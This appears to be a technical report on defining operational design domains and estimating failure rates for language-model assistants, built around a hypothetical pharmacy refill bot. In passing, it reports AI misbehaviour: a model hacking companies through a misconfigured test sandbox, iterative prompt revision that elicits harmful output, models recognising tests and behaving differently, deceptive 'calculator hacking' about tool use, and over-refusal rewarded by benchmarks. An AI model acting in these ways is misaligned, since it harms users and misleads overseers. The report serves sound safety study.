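Exposure to each condition also varies by season. Suppose a fleet crashes ten times as often in heavy rain as in other weather, and heavy rain makes up 2% of its driving in summer and 8% in winter. Its crash rate will be 46% higher in winter, even with the same software on the same streets. An operator who launches in April and publishes results in October would report a rate that is too low for the year. Comparing the fleet with human drivers over the same months removes part of the problem, because rain affects human drivers too, though not necessarily to the same degree.

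A software release changes the failure rates instead. Insurers can usually treat human drivers as a population that changes slowly, whereas Jang describes each release as an abrupt change in risk. The effects of software and place can also interact. A version trained mainly on streets in Phoenix might do worse in San Francisco, so an improvement in one city is weak evidence of an improvement in another.

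Strictly speaking, the count of miles restarts with every release. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. Over the same distance as a version in service for four weeks, human drivers would have between three and four crashes with serious injuries at the benchmark rate. A version that had none would be only just distinguishable from an average human driver, and by then its replacement would be on the road. Operators who quote a total over several years assume that no release made the vehicles much worse. That assumption is plausible on the whole for Waymo, but the school-bus violations of autumn 2025 began with a software update, and a rate for all injury crashes would not have revealed them.

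## Describing and bounding language-model inputs by attributes

The input to a language model is everything the model receives before it responds: instructions, the conversation so far, files, retrieved text and the results of tools. A developer can list attributes of this input much as Khastgir lists attributes of roads. But rainfall rate works as a limit because it has several properties that rarely need to be mentioned in driving standards, and attributes such as topic or purpose may lack them.

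In a hypothetical pharmacy's app, customers use a chat assistant to request refills of prescribed medicines. A language model reads each message, looks up the prescription through a tool and places the order. The pharmacy wants the assistant to handle refills and a pharmacist to handle everything else.

### Five properties of a usable boundary

The definition of an attribute must not depend on how the system performs. A rainfall rate of 12 mm/h, for example, is the same whether or not a shuttle can drive in it. If the pharmacy limited its assistant to "requests it can handle correctly", any request it got wrong would be outside the ODD by definition, so any assistant, however bad, would count as safe inside its ODD. Words like "difficult" and "adversarial" can cause the same problem when a developer applies them after seeing the response.

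Independent assessors must also assign the same value to an attribute. Two engineers with the same kind of rain gauge will get nearly the same figure, but a supplier and a pharmacy may disagree about which requests are "routine". If assessors disagree, the ODD has no single meaning, so a buyer cannot use it to compare suppliers, and any coverage figure depends on who sorted the tests.

An ODD must make it possible to decide whether any given input is inside or outside it. Agreement among assessors is not enough, because they can all agree that they cannot tell. For example, a customer might write, "Same as last time please, and is it OK with grapefruit?" An ODD that allows only refills needs a rule for messages that combine a refill request with another question. It must also define the unit being classified, such as a message or a conversation, because "yes, do that" has no topic without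 the conversation before it. If the ODD leaves a case undecided, the supplier cannot claim to have stated what it vouches for, and the two sides are likely to argue about that case after an accident.

An attribute's value must be available before or while the system acts. A pharmacy may not learn that a customer gave the tablets to somebody else until that person falls ill. Information that arrives this late helps an investigator, but it cannot support a claim that the assistant operates only inside its ODD. Timing is harder to handle for language models because some of their input arrives while they work. When the assistant looks up a prescription, for example, the record may include a free-text note from the doctor, which becomes part of the input. A monitor therefore has to check after every tool result whether the input is still inside the ODD.

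Finally, the system must have a safe action to take outside the boundary. Without one, the developer cannot claim that leaving the ODD is a controlled event, however reliably a program detects the exit.

Driving attributes have these properties to different degrees. Snowfall, which PAS 1883 grades by human sight, has them less fully than wind speed does.

### Attributes that a procedure can settle

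Much of the refill assistant's ODD can rest on values that a program looks up or measures:

| Attribute | Permitted | How a program decides |
|---|---|---|
| User | Adult customer logged in with a password and a code | Login service |
| Language | English or Spanish | Customer's choice from a menu |
| Message length | Up to 1,000 characters | Character count |
| Files | None | Server rejects attachments |
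| Connected tools | Look up a prescription, place a refill, pass the chat to a pharmacist | Configuration file |
| Network access | The pharmacy's own servers | Firewall rules |
| Prescription | In date, refills left, next supply due within seven days, not a controlled drug | Database query |

These limits, like a limit on rainfall, are easy to check. Ryan and McDermid note that simple sensor checks can show when a physical component leaves its safe range, and a character count is at least as simple.

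The procedures still need some thought. Language-detection software may return several languages for "metformin 500 mg", so the table relies on a menu, but a customer who selects English can still write in Polish. Allowing photographs would also allow any text in them. A login shows that somebody has the customer's password and code, but not who is typing.

A stated value can also be false. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reported that test environments meant to be isolated from live networks had internet access because of a configuration error. The pharmacy's developer can guard against this by having the software try to connect to an outside network whenever it starts and shut the assistant down if the connection succeeds.

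The table leaves out the content of the request. "Please refill my metformin" and "Please refill my metformin, I've been dizzy since I started it" can have the same value for every attribute, but a pharmacist should see the second message.

### Topic, purpose and risk

Identifying a message's topic, purpose or potential harm requires interpretation. Purpose is the hardest to identify because the text may not contain it. Customers can state their purpose, but those with something to hide will state a false one.

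Existing taxonomies for language models mostly classify harm. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an association that develops standard tests for AI. Its taxonomy has twelve hazard categories in three groups:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
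| Nonphysical | Intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy |
| Contextual | Specialized advice (election, financial, health, legal), sexual content |

The definitions describe which responses are acceptable, and annotators following the guidance evaluate responses rather than prompts. This suits a benchmark, but it makes the categories unsuitable as ODD limits. An ODD that excluded every input leading to a hazardous response would exclude the system's failures by definition. Categorizing the prompts separately doesn't predict the hazard in the response either. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a prompt written to elicit defamation may produce a response that contains no defamation but helps someone commit a crime.

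The contextual group comes closest to an ODD, because whoever applies the standard can leave out categories that do not matter for a given use. Specialized advice matters a great deal for the pharmacy, but the benchmark's rule is too weak because medical advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, and annotators do not check whether it is accurate. An assistant that recommended the wrong dose and added "please consult a pharmacist" could pass.

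Assessors' agreement on interpreted attributes depends heavily on the category. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives long definitions of three categories, written for Cisco. The definition of harassment has more than 300 lines. Human annotators and language models applied the same definitions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The figures below are for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm. They show how many conversations per 1,000 the three members of a group did not all label the same way.

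| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |

Non-violent crime includes drug offences, so it is the category a pharmacy would care about most. Three people using the same detailed definition failed to agree on 30% of the conversations. Using different definitions increases disagreement. One model labelled the conversations under six definitions, including AILuminate's. Across pairs of label sets, including the human labels, disagreement on non-violent crime ranged from 209 to 587 per 1,000 conversations.

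HarmBench has far more borderline requests than a pharmacy would receive. On real chats from WildChat, a public collection, pairs of leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 chats per 1,000 under the long definitions, compared with as many as 47 under one-paragraph definitions. These figures are low partly because harmful chats are rare. If 10 chats in 1,000 were harassment, a model that flagged all of them and a model that flagged none would disagree on only 10 per 1,000.

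In a sample of the remaining disagreements that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, most were truly ambiguous, and a person could settle them only by deciding beforehand how suspicious to be of the user. A longer definition can clarify what counts as harassment, but it can't supply a purpose that the text leaves out.

Other researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

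κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judging whether model responses broke a stated rule agreed 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76), and people agreed with an automated judge 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71). *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, compares the model GPT-4o with human annotators and gives a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Models also differ among themselves. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the models it tested gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of a sample from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

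Most of these labels describe responses or whole conversations, so they are indirect evidence about inputs. They suggest that assessors can agree fairly well on a narrow question with a written rule, but much less well on a broad category.

A developer could avoid the disagreement by defining topic as whatever a named version of a classifier returns. Each request would then have a single topic, available immediately, but the buyer could no longer tell from the ODD which requests it includes. Engineers can check a rain gauge against a measured volume of water, but they can check a topic classifier only against human labels, which may be poor. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models labelling scientific questions agreed with each other at κ = 0.60, while human raters agreed at only 0.17. A developer who reported only the agreement between models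 would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were.

### A draft for the refill assistant

The pharmacy can rely less on interpreting messages by choosing attributes it can check in its records. Suppose a customer writes, "I've run out early because I'm taking two a day." A classifier might miss the significance, but the database shows that the next supply is not due for two weeks, which puts the request outside the ODD regardless of the message. The ODD can omit the purpose of the request. The assistant cannot verify who will take the tablets, but its ordering tool can reject any quantity that the doctor did not authorise.

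Risk is too vague to use as an attribute, so the draft replaces it with things a customer might mention. Alongside the table of procedural limits, it has two lines that need interpretation:

- The customer asks for a refill or the status of an order, and for nothing else.
- The conversation does not mention a symptom, a side effect, pregnancy, another medicine or a change of dose.

Writing h for the limits that a procedure settles and s for these two lines, the membership function is

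f = h and s.

The draft works in restrictive mode, so anything it does not mention is out of scope. Two assessors can point to the words they based their decisions on, which they could not do with "low risk". They will still need rulings on unusual cases. For instance, "I'm sick of queuing" does not describe a symptom, and "my usual, the doctor's halved it" reports a change of dose.

The developer can make a strong claim about h, such as that no order went through for an expired prescription, and check it against the logs. The claim about s is weaker because it depends on a classifier with an error rate. A customer who feels dizzy but doesn't mention it is also inside the ODD. A paper refill form would miss the dizziness too, so the omission may be acceptable, but the pharmacy should know that the ODD describes what is said in the conversation, not the patient's actual condition.

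### A general-purpose assistant and Level 5

For a general-purpose assistant, h is just as easy to write. The developer lists the supported languages, the maximum length, the accepted file types and the available tools. But users bring tax questions, poems, blood-test results and faulty code, sometimes in one conversation, so in s the developer can only allow every topic and exclude a few, such as help with fraud or weapons. Labellers disagree on broad categories like these.

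The result resembles the unlimited ODD of Level 5, but Level 5 is better defined in two ways. An ADS has only one task, whereas a language model receives its task as part of the input, so allowing unlimited inputs also allows unlimited tasks. Level 5 is also defined by comparison with a typically skilled human driver, and there is no equivalent person for tax law, poetry and debugging together. The developer could compare the assistant with an accountant on tax and a programmer on code, but that already divides the assistant's domain into several.

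*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), an early proposal to extend ODDs to AI systems in general, recommended a division of this sort. Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, argued that general-purpose models have too many applications for anyone to assess their risks without an ODD. Aviation authorities certify each aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general, and Khlaaf argued that developers should likewise assess risks separately for each intended use.

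This is sound advice for a company that builds a product on a general model, since the company knows what it will use the model for. It helps less with a public chat service, where users decide how to use the model after the assessment.

### Proposals for ODDs beyond driving

Khlaaf's taxonomy has five main categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age or religion, and assets such as data and computing equipment. The application category alone has 17 areas. The taxonomy is meant for finding hazards, and a team that goes through it will probably think of some they had missed. It would not work as a membership function, because training data and computing equipment do not vary from one request to the next, and the area "human health" includes both prescription refills and diagnoses.

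Several later proposals concern narrower systems. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) builds ODDs for aviation from the parameters and categories of data a system may receive, rather than from scenarios. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* uses ODDs to help show compliance with the European Union's AI Act. In rail, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 German specification that defines an ODD for AI systems. It also describes a model that inspects photographs of welds, whose ODD limits the image's brightness and rotation (30° either way) and the part's displacement (5 mm). The ODD is so short because engineers can measure all of these quantities.

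*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) comes closer to language models by describing an AI agent's ODD by use case, data, scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. It lists 52 candidate use cases in nine lines of business for this one industry, and the list is explicitly open. A market research agent, for example, should refuse instructions about margin calls. Jurisdiction is easy to look up, but the use case needs interpretation, and the cost of failure is a reason for setting limits rather than a condition to monitor.

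For systems of several agents, the proposal includes the union of their domains and the channel between them. The union is too broad when one agent passes a request to another, because the second agent may receive something that only the first was designed to handle. Each message must fall within the domain of the agent that receives it.

A basic objection to all these proposals is that engineers often use machine learning precisely because nobody can specify the domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, raises this objection and replies that engineers can still set limits for the whole system, such as position, speed and weather. This reply works for the refill assistant because the pharmacy can limit who asks, which prescriptions qualify and what the tools can do, even though nobody can list every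 way of asking for tablets. It works poorly for a general-purpose assistant, which mostly produces text that limits on tools do not constrain.

Ryan and McDermid's objection to relying on human categories also applies to language. A model might handle refill requests reliably but fail on those that mention a rare brand name, even though the ODD doesn't distinguish between the two. As with driving, the developer has to test for such gaps.

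*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* raises a further objection to trees, arguing that complex ODDs need structures that also record relationships between things. Requests often depend on such relationships. For example, whether a daughter may order her father's tablets depends on how she, her father and the account are connected, which a tree of topics can't record. A database of authorised carers can, so the pharmacy can again look up the answer rather than rely on interpretation.

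*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* warns that if conditions drift and engineers retrain a model, they must also manage changes to its ODD, which is slow and expensive. Developers can avoid some of this work by setting limits that do not refer to performance. These limits can stay the same when the model changes, although the developer needs new evidence that the model still works within them.

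### Refusal as a fallback

Unlike a moving vehicle, a chat assistant can stop at any point by declining to answer. For questions of fact, refusal is often a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that in high-stakes uses an agent ask for clarification or abstain rather than make a confident error.

However, refusing a refill can do harm. A customer who has one day's insulin left and is refused late on Saturday night may go without. The pharmacy's fallback must therefore hand the customer to a pharmacist, or give an emergency number when the pharmacy is closed. Like a Level 3 driving system, this fallback relies on a person being available. After a drug recall, hundreds of customers might write at once and leave the pharmacist with a backlog like the one Waymo's remote staff had during the San Francisco power cut.

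Stopping halfway through a task is also risky. If the assistant cancels an old order before placing the new one and then refuses to continue, the customer has no order. The developer has to arrange the steps so that the assistant can safely stop after any of them.

Unnecessary handovers take up a lot of the pharmacist's time. If the assistant has 1,000 conversations a day and 50 are outside its ODD, a monitor that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will send about 93 conversations to the pharmacist. The assistant could have handled about 48 of them, which at six minutes each take nearly five hours a day. A cheaper monitor may make this worse. When Berlin and Swanda compared a small model with a leading one, the small model was the one that flagged too much in 93% of the cases where the two disagreed. They also warn that customers switch off a moderation system that blocks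 too many legitimate conversations.

Benchmark scores can hide this drawback. AILuminate's score is the percentage of responses that violate its standard, so a system that refused every prompt would get the top grade. MLCommons discourages developers from tuning their systems to refuse selectively, but the score doesn't penalize it.

Unlike weather, people can also respond to a refusal. If the assistant explains that it cannot place an order because the customer mentioned dizziness, the customer can start again and leave the dizziness out. Deliberate attackers do this systematically. In a preliminary study described by Ghosh and colleagues, the company PRISM Eval revised prompts step by step to get harmful responses, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The pharmacy can limit such retries by recording the first handover on the customer's account and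 sending later requests for the same medicine to the pharmacist as well.

The pharmacy also needs to know whether the fallback took place, which can be hard to tell from the text of a response. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares an automated judge with one human rater. The judge agreed with the rater on 18 of the 21 responses that the rater called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help. With a single rater, it is unclear which was wrong. If the assistant hands over by calling a tool, the log records every handover, so they can be counted without interpreting the assistant's wording.

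## Coverage and frequency claims about language-model inputs

The pharmacy can turn the draft ODD for its refill assistant into a grid of tests. Two languages, five ranges of message length, four styles of writing and ten groups of medicines make 400 bins. Suppose the assistant passes a few tests in every bin, and the pharmacy wants to conclude that it will rarely fail a customer. That conclusion depends on three conditions:

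- Inputs in one bin produce similar behaviour, so a few tests can stand for the rest.
- The pharmacy can measure how often customers' messages fall into each bin, and these shares stay about the same.
- Customers do not choose what to write in response to how the assistant behaves.

The pharmacy can determine a bin's failure rate from the tests only if the assistant behaves similarly across the inputs in that bin, and it can combine the bins into an overall rate only if their shares are stable. If customers respond to the assistant, the shares depend on the failure rates, so the pharmacy cannot measure the two separately and multiply them.

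Driving partly meets these conditions. Assuming that situations in the same bin are similar is fair for braking but poor for learned perception. Weather services and road authorities have recorded rain and traffic for decades. The frequencies vary by city and season, but neither a software release nor the vehicle's behavior changes how often it rains. Other drivers do respond to the vehicle, but most of a driving taxonomy covers roads, weather and light. In contrast, people write most of a chat assistant's input and can change it whenever they like.

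The messages in a bin do not need to be similar if the pharmacy's tests are a random sample of the messages customers write in that bin. The average result then estimates the bin's failure rate, however much individual results vary. Before launch, though, the pharmacy has no customer messages to sample and has to write the tests itself.

### One task in many wordings

Researchers can test similarity by keeping a task fixed and changing only how the prompt looks. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) recounts an early study by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to spacing, separators and capitalization moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Those models are now obsolete, and many people assumed that larger ones would not have this problem.

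Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested that assumption on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six models with publicly available weights. They altered prompts from eight standard question sets in four ways: introducing typos or spacing errors, padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, adding material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or having GPT-4o paraphrase the question. Human and automated judges checked samples of the altered prompts and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

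The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice sets.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typical falls are smaller, because each figure describes the worst change in its group. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look weaker than it is in normal use. But step-by-step reasoning only reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three kinds of word-level change from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The small effect of paraphrasing may also be misleading, because a model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the language in a way that a hurried customer would not.

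Average accuracy doesn't show whether failures depend on the question or on its wording, which matters more for coverage. Two assistants might each answer 80% of prompts correctly, but one fails on the same fifth of the questions however a customer words them, while the other can answer every question but fails on a fifth of the wordings. Testing each question once identifies the questions the first assistant gets wrong. For the second, it shows only the average, and a question that passed may later fail if it contains a typo.

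Romanou and colleagues separate the two patterns by splitting the variance of the results. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

All of the first assistant's variance is between questions, while all of the second's is within them. About half the variance was within questions in most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter was in the two commercial models. These within-question shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from the model's randomness.

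Every bin in the pharmacy's grid is far broader than a single question with one right answer. If behaviour varies this much within one question, one test per bin is weak evidence about the bin. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) notes that grouping interactions by meaning adds the assumption that interactions in the same group are equivalent. The pharmacy can rely less on this assumption by running many tests per bin, each with random typos, spacing and phrasing.

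Testing one change at a time also misses how changes combine. On one question set, pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did, and the result depended on which change came first. According to the review in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), reordering the worked examples in a prompt can alone cause large swings in accuracy, although models that receive hundreds of examples are much less sensitive to it.

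Finally, an input may look like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test suite as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. Most of the test transcripts were recognisable by their format. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so it could treat a test and a customer's message differently even if they shared every attribute in the grid.

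### Combinatorial tests of language models

Several groups have applied combinatorial testing to language models. *ASTRAL* (2025) defines "safety coverage" over three attributes of a prompt: the category of harm, the writing style and the persuasion technique. Testers can add other attributes, such as language, and use combinatorial methods to limit the number of tests.

In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared such methods with alternatives. Three of the four researchers work at BMW, and they tested, among other systems, an in-car assistant that finds restaurants and other venues. They describe a request by its content (venue, price, rating), its style (politeness, slang) and its flaws (missing words, filler words, or words that sound like the intended ones). The 13 attributes for the navigation tests have 11,664,000 combinations. Each run of 1,000 tests covers less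 than 0.01% of them.

In a separate study of six models' responses to unsafe requests, Sorokin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing tests:

- picking combinations at random;
- combinatorial testing based on groups of four attributes;
- ASTRAL, with its original attributes;
- an evolutionary search, which recombines and alters the inputs that came closest to causing a failure.

ASTRAL found more failures than both random and combinatorial testing on only two of the six models. On the other four, the three methods performed about equally. Across the safety and navigation studies, the evolutionary search found about 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods.

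That is a poor result for coverage as a way of finding faults, but failures were common in this study. Even on GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to make fail, 27% of the search's safety tests failed. Random tests find many failures at rates like that, whereas combinatorial testing is most useful for faults that need a particular combination. The counts are also rough, because a language model judged the responses and made a fair number of mistakes.

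A language model also wrote the requests from the chosen attribute values. Two experts rated about 93.5% of a sample of 50 navigation requests as valid, so a few tests probably fell outside their intended bins. The tester has to check whether a sentence is polite, indirect and slangy, whereas a tester on a track can measure the rain.

The choice of attributes also determines what a coverage figure means, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about pictures. Suppose a tester can alter a picture in five ways, each at four strengths, and the question likewise. If each altered version counts as one value, the picture and the question have 20 values each, and covering every pair takes 400 tests. If the kind and strength of each change are separate attributes, 25 tests can cover every pair of values. Both sets of tests reach 100% pairwise coverage, but the smaller set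 leaves 375 of the 400 combinations of altered picture and question untried. *M$^3$-Test* therefore rates a set of tests by the failures it exposes on requests that the model handled correctly before any change.

### How often people ask for what

Operators of chat assistants have far more data about their inputs than most road authorities have about traffic. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and classified one message from each. A language model assigned every message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read the text. They then grouped the categories into seven topics, of which these five changed most or were largest:

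| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | About 29% | About 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | About 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | Just over 7% |

The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025, while daily messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion.

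To check the classifier, people labeled 149 messages from WildChat. Pairs of people agreed on a message's topic at κ = 0.47, and the classifier agreed with the people's most common label at κ = 0.56. Its agreement on whether a message concerned work was higher, at κ = 0.83. The classifier assigned too few messages to seeking information and too many to practical guidance, which are easy to confuse. If that bias stayed the same all year, the changes in the table are more reliable than the levels.

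Changes of this size can alter an overall failure rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose an assistant fails on 1 in 1,000 requests for information and 1 in 10,000 other messages. With the shares from July 2024, it would fail on about 23 in 100,000 messages. With the shares from a year later, it would fail on about 32 in 100,000, or 40% more. Because people were also sending almost six times as many messages, the number of failures would have grown about eightfold.

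A topic's share of the inputs to one language-model product cannot be assumed to hold for another. Programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. A 2025 study by Handa and colleagues at Anthropic found that it accounts for 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the fact that Handa and colleagues counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

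Handa and colleagues used Clio, Anthropic's system for studying conversations without having people read them. *Clio* (2024) describes how the system groups millions of conversations by similarity and has a language model summarise the groups. This can reveal uses that nobody thought to list. But if the groups are formed separately for each month, they may not match from one month to the next, so measuring a trend requires a fixed set of categories.

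### What the usage figures leave out

These studies provide good evidence about common requests on consumer products, but much less evidence about the inputs that matter most in a safety case.

| Exposure claim | What the usage studies offer |
|---|---|
| A quarter of consumer ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 were about writing | Good support, within the classifier's error |
| The share will be the same next year | Little support, since it fell by a third in one year |
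| Businesses make similar requests | None from Chatterji and colleagues, who excluded business, enterprise and education plans |
| Harmful requests of a given kind make up 1 in 100,000 | Very little, because of exclusions and classifier errors |
| A given share of tool results contains misleading text | None, because the researchers classified users' messages |

Rare harmful requests are hard to count. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned accounts, which probably sent more of these requests than most accounts. Clio removes groups with few conversations to protect privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 as an example of the threshold. At that threshold, Clio would remove a request that made up less than 0.005% of a million conversations if it formed its own group. Classifier errors also overwhelm small shares. If a topic makes up 0.1% of messages, a classifier that finds all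 of them but wrongly adds 1% of the others will report 1.1%.

Excluding business use from a sample can also create an apparent trend. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help may have fallen in their sample because programmers moved to coding tools that use OpenAI's API, which the sample excludes. So the fall does not necessarily mean that people asked models for less technical help.

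The pharmacy could count its own customers' messages after launch, with far fewer exclusions. It would still need a separate count of doctors' notes and other text that reaches the assistant through its prescription tool.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to real conversations can estimate failure rates without sorting inputs into bins. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI do this before releasing a new model. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated grader then checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of responses showing each kind is its forecast rate for the new model. After release, the same grader checks real conversations to test the forecast.

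This method needs a taxonomy of failures but not one of inputs. Common requests appear often in the sample, just as common conditions do in random road tests. The inputs in a bin no longer need to be similar, but the forecast still assumes that next month's users will resemble last month's.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. On the categories that OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts also covers, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

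For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates did stay about the same, which favours that assumption, but the replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

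Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that ordinary use changed only moderately between two releases, which is encouraging for claims about frequency. Old conversations were still useful, as forecasts based on WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data.

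But these results cover only a narrow range of use. The ChatGPT sample excluded business customers, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files. Misbehaviour rates also often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, although changes to the system's standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

Agents are harder to replay because the new model may call a tool that the old one did not. Letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code and past tool results. A model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to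 chance. Reconstructing a pharmacy's stock, prescriptions and doctors' notes at a past date would be harder than copying code.

Replay also misses failures that are not in the sample. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate the risk of rare harmful responses by extrapolation. A language model can respond to the same input in different ways, so an input that usually gets a safe response might get a harmful one in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful response the input's elicitation probability, p.

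The method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of inputs, typically 100 to 1,000, from the same source as those expected in service.
2. Estimate p for each input. The model's own probabilities give this directly for one specific response. Otherwise, the tester samples many responses and counts the harmful ones.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least that high.
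4. Extend the line to a larger number of inputs, and convert the score back into a probability.

With n for the number of inputs, the line is

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b come from the fit. An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow along such a line:

| Inputs | Typical highest p among them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

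Each tenfold increase in inputs halves the number of zeros. A developer who tried 1,000 inputs once each would almost certainly see no failure, but one of the first 100,000 inputs in service would probably have a 10% chance of causing a failure.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail forms a straight line on this scale. They do not prove this assumption, but they support it by analogy with how language models improve during training and by checking the fit.

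They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also made the more dangerous mistake of underestimating in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line.

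In another experiment, a random sample of inputs was useful for forecasting a model's behaviour even though it did not cover every category of input. Jones and colleagues tested whether instructions from a business customer could lead a model to favour actions such as seeking power. They generated about 100,000 sets of instructions from a grid of 21 fields of work, 15 tones, 3 levels of detail and 3 levels of use of examples, or 2,835 bins. A sample of 1,000 could reach at most 35% of the bins, but forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the undesirable answer were off by only 0.05 on average. The questions were artificial and had two possible answers, so open-ended behaviour may be harder to forecast.

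Such a forecast assumes that the ten highest scores already belong to the extreme tail, that the tester can recognise the harmful behaviour, and that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample. It also assumes that the extrapolation holds well beyond the experiments, which never exceeded a thousandfold increase, whereas large services handle billions of inputs a day. Even then, a different sample may give a noticeably different line.

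Later researchers have built on the method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests similar forecasts on 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the wordings to predict the rest. If paraphrases of one request fall on both sides of that split, the test is easier than a real deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that forecasts of their worst failures become more accurate. That would help a developer decide whether to release a model, though a predictable model can still fail often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

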